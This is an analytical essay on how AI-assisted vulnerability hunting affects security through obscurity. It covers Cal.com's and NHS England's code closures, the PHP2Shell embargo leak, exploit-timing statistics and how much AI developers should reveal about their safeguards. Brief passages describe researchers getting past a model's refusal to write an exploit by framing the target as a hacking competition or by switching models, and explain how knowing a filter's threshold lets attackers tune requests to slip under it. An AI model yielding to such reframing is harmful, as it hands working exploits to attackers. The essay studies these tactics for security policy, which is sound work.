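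Even before AI, people could spot security fixes that were published without explanation. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a Linux developer who fixed a serious flaw in public that spring but told only a closed list of security engineers what the change was for. Somebody else noticed the change, worked out its purpose and explained it publicly. With AI, an attacker can check every change instead of only the few that look suspicious.

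In another case, secrecy lasted longer and worked better until some of the information leaked. On August 24, the security company Wiz, which had used AI models in its search, privately reported a serious flaw in PHP, the language used by a large share of the world's websites. Two flaws and their fixes were due to be published in October. On October 20, the flaws' register numbers leaked without any technical details. A security firm then mistakenly posted a video of a working attack, and by Willison's account exploits were circulating that night, before the fixes came out the next day.

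The video gave attackers more information than a rumour would have, and we don't know whether they used AI. The eight weeks before the leak are evidence in favour of secrecy, because we have no report of anyone attacking the flaw in that time, even though it was in code that anyone could read and many people had AI tools that could look for it.

### How soon do real attacks follow?

Laboratory tests measure how fast someone could write an exploit. Records of real attacks should show whether attackers have become faster, but the available figures are poor.

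Xiao and colleagues offer three older figures for comparison. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix in 2017. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. In 2023, a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks to appear. Two famous incidents and one sample are too little evidence to establish a trend. WannaCry's makers used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, so the 59 days don't measure how long it takes to work backwards from a fix to an exploit.

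The most recent claim is that the mean time to exploit has become negative. tl;dr sec repeats this without explaining how it was calculated. The mean can fall below zero because attackers exploit some flaws before the maker fixes them. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 10 days after the fix and a fifth 60 days before it. The mean is −4 days, although the typical flaw still gave users 10 days to install the update. One flaw that a spy agency had used for years before the fix could drag down the average for a hundred others.

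The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, since they have no attack date. A convincing series would follow the same kinds of flaw every year, give the median, and include flaws that attackers ignored. It would also have to separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as criminals getting better organised. Without such a series, the case that attacks now come sooner rests mainly on experiments and individual incidents like the one with PHP.

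### Have the opportunists come back?

There is good evidence that far more people are looking for flaws. The maintainer of rclone, an open-source program for copying files to online storage, wrote on a discussion forum that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month, roughly 240 times the earlier rate. He thought about three quarters contained something worth looking at.

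The whole industry has seen a similar change. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which reports of serious flaws rise sharply from April 2026 to around 1,500 in June. Both figures count only reported flaws, and criminals don't report what they find. But they show that looking for flaws now takes little effort, so it is reasonable to expect that some of the people looking intend to do harm.

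Park and Park's model suggests that AI help could be a problem for hidden systems in particular. In the numerical example, if AI lowers the cost of examining a hidden system from 6 to 2, bad hackers start to examine it but good ones still don't, so the system loses its safety without gaining any helpful reviewers. If the cost falls almost to zero, good hackers examine it too. This assumes that AI helps both kinds of hacker equally and doesn't change their rewards.

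Owners of unusual systems probably have the most to lose when attackers have AI help. Exploits for popular software already took little work per victim, but few attackers would have written a custom one for a single blog with renamed database tables. With AI, custom attacks can take little work too.

Hacktron's later work is the best evidence for this. The team adapted its libheif attack to Slack, Meta and others, usually without knowing which version of the library a company ran or what surrounded it. With AI, each new target usually took one or two days, though Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* gives a range of one to three days from the first probe to running code on the company's computers.

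The project cost less than $3,000 in model fees, not counting the time of three skilled researchers who worked on it for two months. At a hypothetical rate of $10,000 per person per month, their time would cost $60,000, more than twenty times the fees. AI made the team much faster, but an opportunist who had to hire such a team would still look for an easier target.

### Defences that only take patience

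Carlini and colleagues divide defences into those that make an attack tedious and those that put up a hard barrier. A model can work through tedious steps quickly, and many copies of it can work at once. They therefore expect defences that rely mainly on tedium to become considerably weaker, and hard barriers to remain important.

If AI made each guess at a key a thousand times cheaper, the defender could compensate by adding 10 bits to the key, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A company that relies on keeping its design secret has no similar fix. If an expert once needed $1 million to work out the design and AI cuts that to $1,000, the company would have to make the design a thousand times more confusing to compensate, and its own engineers would have to maintain it.

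Randomised memory addresses are one of the hard barriers on Carlini and colleagues' list, and they held in some tests. The team ran several thousand scans of the Linux kernel and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Mythos Preview couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack because Linux has several layers of defence. When the model already had a user account, it produced nearly a dozen exploits by chaining two to four flaws, in some cases using one of them to learn the random address.

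Hacktron's work shows how quickly a better model can overcome a barrier. On July 24, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit for libheif with address randomisation off, but failed in several sessions with it on. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening. The new model had an exploit working on a local computer within three hours, and by 6 the next morning the team had an attack that worked against the forum software's normal settings. The secret address was no easier to guess than the day before, but a defender who had tested the barrier with Opus 4.8 would have overestimated its strength.

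AI may help attackers break even good cryptography. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview found weaknesses in popular cryptography libraries, but these were programming mistakes and not flaws in the underlying mathematics. In a post that Willison quotes, the cryptographer Matthew Green gives a 15% chance that people will in practice lose confidence in today's public-key encryption, which lets strangers set up a secure connection. This is one expert's guess about a worst case. If it happened, defenders would at least know which systems used the broken method, because the methods are public.

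### What an attacker with AI still lacks

When a filter runs only on a company's own servers, an attacker has no copy to take apart. He has to learn about it by sending requests, which the company can count and block even when AI writes them for him.

This limit is weaker than it sounds, because private systems contain public parts. The forum run on OpenAI's behalf used software that was available to anyone, and Hacktron practised on its own copy before attacking the real forum. The companies in Hacktron's later project kept their setups private, which made the attacks harder. Some attacks took thousands of uploads and repeatedly crashed the image-processing programs. Each crash gave the company a chance to notice the attack, but as far as Hacktron knows, only Shopify did.

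Most of the evidence also comes from demonstrations. Anthropic sells the models it tests, Hacktron and Calif sell security services, and all three benefit if people take the danger seriously. None of them had to avoid arrest, as a criminal would. Real attackers do use AI (ARTEX is one example), but they may not use it to reverse engineer secret designs, because using stolen passwords is often easier.

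Hacktron said its work was not completely autonomous and that skilled human guidance was still important. Its researchers chose the target and guessed that breaking into the forum might lead further. Carlini and colleagues, however, report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a way to take over a computer remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. Those engineers worked at the company that made the model and could ask colleagues for help.

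Developers have also tried to keep the best models away from attackers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks was one of the main reasons for its limited release. The restriction delayed attackers for some time. By late September, Anthropic had compared Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. On 100 tasks from an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Earlier models such as Opus 4.6 had never done so.

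Both rates are low, and a gap of two points on 100 tasks may be due to chance. The benchmark covers binary exploitation, which people practise both with and without source code, so it is only indirect evidence about closed products. But it suggests that a restricted release delayed attackers by about half a year. Refusals delay them less. When Opus refused to write an exploit for a remote system, Hacktron disguised the target as a hacking competition, and Madhavapeddy switched models.

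Defenders have the same AI tools, and the owner of closed software also has the source code. Microsoft, for example, uses an AI system called MDASH to search its own closed code for flaws. In Anderson's example, flaws are five times harder to find without the source code, so if the owner tests for 10,000 hours, the attacker needs 50,000. AI that speeds up both sides equally doesn't change that ratio. But if AI also reconstructs the code so well that flaws are only 1.2 times harder for the attacker to find, the attacker needs only 12,000 hours.

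Finding flaws first helps only if the owner can fix them. By April, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Willison and a colleague used three AI models to examine their own database program, then spent almost a week working on the fixes. GitHub assigns register numbers for many projects, and rclone's maintainer said the wait for a number had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks. A company that runs its software only on its own servers has an advantage because it can install a fix immediately and doesn't have to release old and new versions that attackers could compare.

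### Open code first, closed products soon after

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published in April 2026 on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the veteran security writer Bruce Schneier expected open-source software to be the main target, because flaws are easier to find in source code. He listed AI's performance on closed commercial products among the unknowns, but believed the tools would soon be good enough to find flaws in a shipped copy without the source code.

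The first part of the forecast has held up fairly well. The flaws in libheif, PHP and the OCaml library were all in open code, and rclone, which received many reports, is also open source. Ransbotham's study had already found that attackers targeted open-source flaws sooner, long before AI could help them. But the line between open and closed software is less clear than the forecast implies. Slack and GitHub Enterprise are closed products, and Hacktron got into both through an open-source library inside them.

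The second part is now true of what AI can do. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 21 Windows flaws from compiled files when it could use the fixes to locate them, and Anthropic and Calif both report finding new flaws in closed products. All of these results come from developers and security firms, so the second part is still a forecast about what criminals do.

Schneier expected internet-connected devices to suffer most, from cars and security cameras to the equipment that runs power grids and chemical plants. Their software tends to be worse, and often nobody is responsible for updating it. Xiao and colleagues share this worry about medical devices and industrial controls. Many of these products have been safe mainly because studying them was dull, specialised and unrewarding. Their owners may be unable to install a fix even when one is available, so a drop in *k* leaves such a device exposed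 for as long as it stays in use.

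## Should developers hide more because attackers have AI?

In spring 2026, a software company and England's health service both withdrew code from public view and gave AI as the reason. Other people have to decide how long to keep quiet about an unfixed flaw, and AI developers have to decide how much to reveal about their safeguards. The strength of the argument for secrecy in each case depends mostly on how long the secret has to last and whether anyone fixes the weaknesses in the meantime.

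### Cal.com closes its source code

Cal.com, which makes software for booking appointments, closed its code on April 14, 2026, after five years as open source. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet gives security as the only reason. He argues that AI can now scan a public codebase systematically, so publishing the code is "increasingly like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". He adds that each AI security product finds different flaws, which left the company unsure what was secure.

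Pumfleet, the company's chief executive, admits that closing the code isn't a perfect solution, and he hopes to reopen it one day. (He was less cautious on LinkedIn, where FOSS Force found him declaring that "Open source is dead".)

Cal.com has more to gain from secrecy than many companies, because it runs its product as an online service. Attackers have no copy of the server's program to take apart, and a private repository hides each fix until the company has installed it. Pumfleet doesn't mention hiding fixes, but it may be the best argument for closing the source code.

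Cal.com's case is weaker when it comes to its old code. The company released a version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, and Pumfleet says the production code differs significantly from it, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data. He doesn't say whether the rewritten parts had ever been public. If they had, anyone could already have copied them.

### The reply from a company that stayed open

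Discourse makes forum software and has published its code for 13 years. In its reply to Cal.com, it agrees that AI has made flaws much faster to find (Discourse, 2026). But a web application sends much of its code to every user's browser, and attackers can study that code and probe the rest from outside. Closing the repository therefore mostly reduces how many defenders can see the whole system.

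Discourse also says it scans its own code with AI. A model examines hundreds of parts of the program one at a time. An agent then has to write a test that demonstrates each suspected flaw on a working copy before a member of staff looks at it. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues that these scans had found. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at list price, or about $50 on a subsidised subscription.

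These figures are less favourable to openness than Discourse suggests. Cal.com's staff can run the same scan on their closed code for the same money, while an attacker can run it only on open code like Discourse's. Openness adds the work of outsiders. Discourse says hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches, but it doesn't say how many of its serious flaws they found. It has also paused cash rewards for reports, because AI produces so many that the company finds it hard to judge them fairly.

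Nor do 13 years without evidence of harm settle much, since nearly all of them came before AI could do this work.

Outsiders did help Cal.com at least once. WhyOps (2026) reports that in January, the company Gecko Security used AI to find flaws that let an attacker completely take over accounts on Cal.com's service. WhyOps thinks this shows that Cal.com was shutting out the people who could save it. Pumfleet could cite the same discovery for his side, because a criminal with the same tool might have found the flaws first.

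Discourse suspects that security is a convenient explanation for a business decision, since open code lets a rival sell a cheaper copy of the product. It offers no evidence that this was Cal.com's motive, and it has its own commercial reasons for wanting customers to trust open code. A company that closes its code to shut out competitors can still be right that doing so makes attacks harder.

### NHS England does the same

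On April 29, 2026, NHS England, which runs digital services for the English health system, told its staff that "all source code repositories must be private by default" from May 11, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). The guidance named Anthropic's Mythos model and, according to mHealthSpot's *NHS closes hundreds of open source repositories over AI security fears*, warned that public code could reveal details of a system's architecture and configuration, which AI models can now read and piece together on a large scale.

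Researchers with access to Mythos prompted this by telling NHS England that the model could expose "pretty severe" flaws in open-source software used across the health service, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of a *Health Service Journal* report. One of the researchers who found the flaws said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". If the flaws were in software that many organisations use, NHS England couldn't hide them by closing its own repositories.

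The best defence of the order is that NHS England had hundreds of repositories and needed time to check them. It called the measure temporary, but Root.cz's *Britové se bojí Mythosu a mění pravidla pro veřejné repozitáře* (2026) points out that NHS England gave no end date and that many of the repositories reportedly held only non-sensitive material, such as documentation and parts of user interfaces. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reported on November 23 that the withdrawals were continuing, although NHS England's own standard requires new code to be "open and reusable".

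Closing the repositories did little to protect code that was already public. In *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source*, Eden (2026) says he helped make sure that every NHS repository had a backup. Someone else archived repositories withdrawn by other parts of the British government, and Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) describes that archive as flotsam and jetsam rather than state secrets. An attacker who had made the same copies wouldn't have announced it, as these two collectors did.

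An old copy of the code remains useful to an attacker as long as the system still runs that code. Closing the repository hides only later changes, so it offers almost no protection unless the owner then rewrites or repairs the code.

The people most likely to stop looking for flaws when code is hidden are those who would have reported them. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for publicly funded software to be open, lists independent experts, researchers and other public bodies among them in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026). They can still read backup copies of the code, but they can't tell whether a flaw in an old copy is still in the live system, whereas an attacker can try to exploit it there. In Park and Park's model, a moderate obstacle likewise drives away helpful hackers before it drives away criminals.

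### Open by default, with exceptions

The British government has since told its departments not to follow NHS England's example. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, keeps openness as the default. It says that source code can speed up an attacker's analysis and that AI may increase this advantage, but that the effect is modest compared with whether the system has weaknesses and how fast its owner repairs them. The guidance cites "user research" for this and gives no attack data, so it is better evidence of what experienced teams believe than of how much access to the code helps attackers.

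A department that wants to close a repository has to write a short threat model that names the attacker, what publication would add and the realistic path to harm. Suppose a tax office has a program that selects returns for a fraud check. Publication would tell a dishonest taxpayer which figures trigger a check, and he could then stay just below them. That seems a good reason for an exception. For a program that draws the buttons on a web page, it would be hard to name anything that publication would add or a realistic path to harm.

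Under the guidance, exceptions need a time limit and regular re-approval. It warns that closing code can become a "one-way door", because private code diverges from the last public version and becomes harder to publish safely. It also rules out secrecy as a substitute for maintenance. If nobody can maintain a service, the department should find someone who can or shut it down.

Even this policy keeps some obscurity. Departments should leave passwords out of every repository, public or private, and keep internal network addresses, administration pages and security thresholds out of public ones. Most of these are small details that a team can change without rewriting the program, so they are better suited to secrecy than a whole design is.

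### Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready

Researchers who find a flaw usually practise coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and publish the details afterwards. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo. The embargo is a form of obscurity, but it has an end date, and the maker uses the time to build a fix that will still work after the flaw is public.

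Software makers also try to release a fix everywhere at once, because a fix reveals the flaw. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* makes the same point about filters that block attacks across a large network. An attacker can send requests, see which ones the new filter blocks, and work out what it detects. Fastly sells such filtering and was criticising a competitor, but its reasoning is sound.

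The two PHP flaws of October 2026, known as PHP2Shell, severely tested this system. About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP. Wiz reported a flaw on August 24, and the fixes were due on October 22. The timeline below combines the PHP Foundation's account from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) with Amazon's records from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

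| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | An Amazon honeypot records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' register numbers spread online, without technical details |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif, one of the firms that found the flaws, mistakenly posts a video of a working attack |
| October 21, about 02:00 | Amazon's honeypots start to record further attempts |
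| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes files that contain the fixes |
| October 21, 14:00 | The PHP project releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |

The embargo held for eight weeks with one known exception, the attempt on October 17. Amazon doesn't know how that attacker learned of the flaws. The embargo failed only if somebody bound by it told the attacker, who may have found the flaws independently.

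Secrecy clearly mattered, because attacks surged when it ended. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions. If Wiz had published everything on August 24, a similar wave might have arrived before any fix existed. Even so, for the 18 hours between the video and the release, a working attack was on display and defenders had no official fix.

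### Why the embargo broke

No one seems to have meant any harm. The self-employed consultant whose forum post helped spread the news wanted other people to prepare for an urgent update. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he says his contact told him there was no embargo, and that her contact had told her the same.

Chainguard deliberately released the fix before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had consulted several other researchers and that the company had released the fix to the public, not only to its customers. The PHP Foundation replied that attackers could now examine the fix for more than six hours while most users still couldn't get one. Attacks had already started, which makes Lorenc's decision easier to understand, but it helped only people who could use Chainguard's files.

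An embargo is fragile partly because so many people have to know about the flaw. Suppose 100 people at software suppliers and hosting companies learn of it, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it before the fix. The chance that at least one does is 63%. With 20 people it is 18%, but far fewer suppliers will have a fix ready when the embargo ends. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* notes that the usual rules for sharing such information aren't legally binding and work only because the participants want them to.

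The damage was smaller than many people feared. Some organisations took their websites offline, including London's Metropolitan Police and the Australian cyber agency whose site carried its advice about the flaws. But about three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* found only a handful of confirmed break-ins among millions of attempts. It warns that earlier break-ins may still come to light.

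Yotam Perkal, a researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), thinks randomised memory addresses partly explain the attackers' lack of success. He says most of the public attack programs don't work reliably on real systems, although he expects better ones. This defence didn't depend on the embargo, which had already failed.

### Smaller circles and restricted models

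After a leak like this, people who find flaws have a reason to tell fewer people next time, and some may share only within private groups they trust. That would make leaks less likely, but it would also give less warning to the small hosting firms and independent consultants who will have to install the fix at short notice. Nobody has measured how far this has gone, so for now it is only a reasonable expectation.

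Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was a similar trade-off on a larger scale, because it gave selected partners time to fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Neowin's *Is this the end?* (2026) lists Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase among the partners, and Root.cz adds the Linux Foundation.

The case for this is the same as for an embargo, except that nobody can set the end date in advance, because it depends on when another company releases a model that is about as good. Here that may have taken half a year. Organisations outside the group also have to act on second-hand information. NHS England learned about its problem from researchers who had access, and closed its repositories within weeks. If it could have run the model on its own code, it might have been able to close only the ones that needed it.

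### More flaws than anyone can fix

A flaw in open code can remain unfixed even after its maintainers know about it, though supporters of openness often assume that a flaw gets fixed once enough people can see it. The PHP code had been open to everyone for decades. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years. They didn't at first consider it a concern, and they debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

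A fix also protects only those who install it. When the flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations ran versions that no longer received regular support. The PHP team made emergency fixes for some of these versions, but IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* says version 7.3 and older got none.

AI is adding to the backlog of security findings much faster than anyone is adding maintainers. Discourse cites a 30-day trial in which OpenAI's security tool scanned 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or about 380 a day. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from AI and technology companies for open-source security, which would come to about $1,100 for each finding from that trial. In May, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team funded by some of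 this money.

The backlog weakens the claim that openness leads to repair, but closing the code wouldn't have given PHP more programmers. It supports a narrower kind of secrecy, in which developers withhold the details of a flaw while someone is working on it, up to a deadline. Without a deadline, an overstretched team can leave a flaw unfixed for two years, as PHP's did, and an attacker may find it in the meantime.

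### What should AI developers reveal about their safeguards?

The case for more openness about AI systems draws heavily on this history. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park argue that AI companies are repeating an argument that the software industry used for decades. They don't accuse any particular developer of using security as an excuse for secrecy. They draw three lessons from the software dispute that they argue also apply to AI.

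Designers should state plainly what a system does *not* protect against. Security engineers do this routinely, while work on AI has concentrated on what systems do guarantee. Outsiders also find flaws if companies let them, yet the terms of service of many AI products forbid or discourage the search. Ordinary users can't judge these systems and can't always avoid them, so they need experts who can check on their behalf.

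Their main example is anonymised data. Companies such as AOL and Netflix published user records with the names removed, and researchers then showed how to identify people in them. Sceptics had raised doubts earlier, but organisations became more careful only after these demonstrations. An AI company that discourages attacks on its safeguards may likewise trust those safeguards for too long.

The analogy with software is weakest for repair. PHP's programmers could change the faulty code, and anyone who installed the update was safe from that flaw. A jailbreak usually works because of a general tendency in the model, which no single line of code controls. The developer can train the model to refuse that request or add a filter, but a slightly different request may still work. Training on known attacks did little to strengthen the MetaSecAlign defence once Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks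 to it. Publishing a jailbreak may therefore help attackers for much longer than publishing a software flaw.

The longer version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* mentions AI safety researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity might be a better comparison for this reason. Nobody can send out an update that makes people immune to a newly published pathogen, so biologists have more reason to keep dangerous details secret.

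Hall and colleagues themselves raise another difficulty, which is that a safeguard often relies on a score, and people who know the score can aim for it. If a filter blocks every request it rates above 0.8 for danger, an attacker who knows this can keep rewriting a request until it scores 0.79. They think this problem has no good equivalent in security, but there is a similar one behind the British guidance that departments should keep security thresholds out of public code.

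### What to withhold, and from whom

Developers usually withhold details of a safeguard to protect trade secrets or prevent misuse. Protecting trade secrets may be a good reason, but it has nothing to do with whether the safeguard works. Preventing misuse is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, an exact threshold or the list of phrases a filter looks for, but a poor reason to withhold what kinds of misuse the safeguard is meant to stop or how often it failed against testers who knew its design. The measured benefit of hiding a defence has mostly been small, and customers can't judge a safeguard without those failure rates.

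In cryptography, some parts of a system are already public while others are secret. NIST chooses standard ciphers through public competitions that require a full description of every candidate. Companies then use the winning cipher inside products whose designs they keep secret. An AI developer could similarly publish its filter's general design and keep the settings private.

When details are too risky to publish, developers can share them with outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview's capabilities and published its findings while most people had no access to the model. Evaluators can also test safeguards this way if the developer gives them the design. They would then measure how well the safeguards work against someone who knows the design, and the public would learn the results without seeing the design itself.

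A few invited testers can't replace thousands of strangers, and a developer that picks its own testers may prefer lenient ones. Hall and colleagues also report that some AI researchers have been told to cut parts of their findings. An evaluator should at least be free to publish success rates without the developer's permission, even if both agree to keep the attacks private.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks, but lets them remove details to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets companies omit anything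 from their public summaries that would undermine their safeguards.

So a developer can't fairly object that these rules would force it to hand its plans to attackers. But the developer makes the first decision about what is too dangerous to publish, and only someone who has seen the full document can tell whether a cut was necessary or just spared the developer embarrassment.
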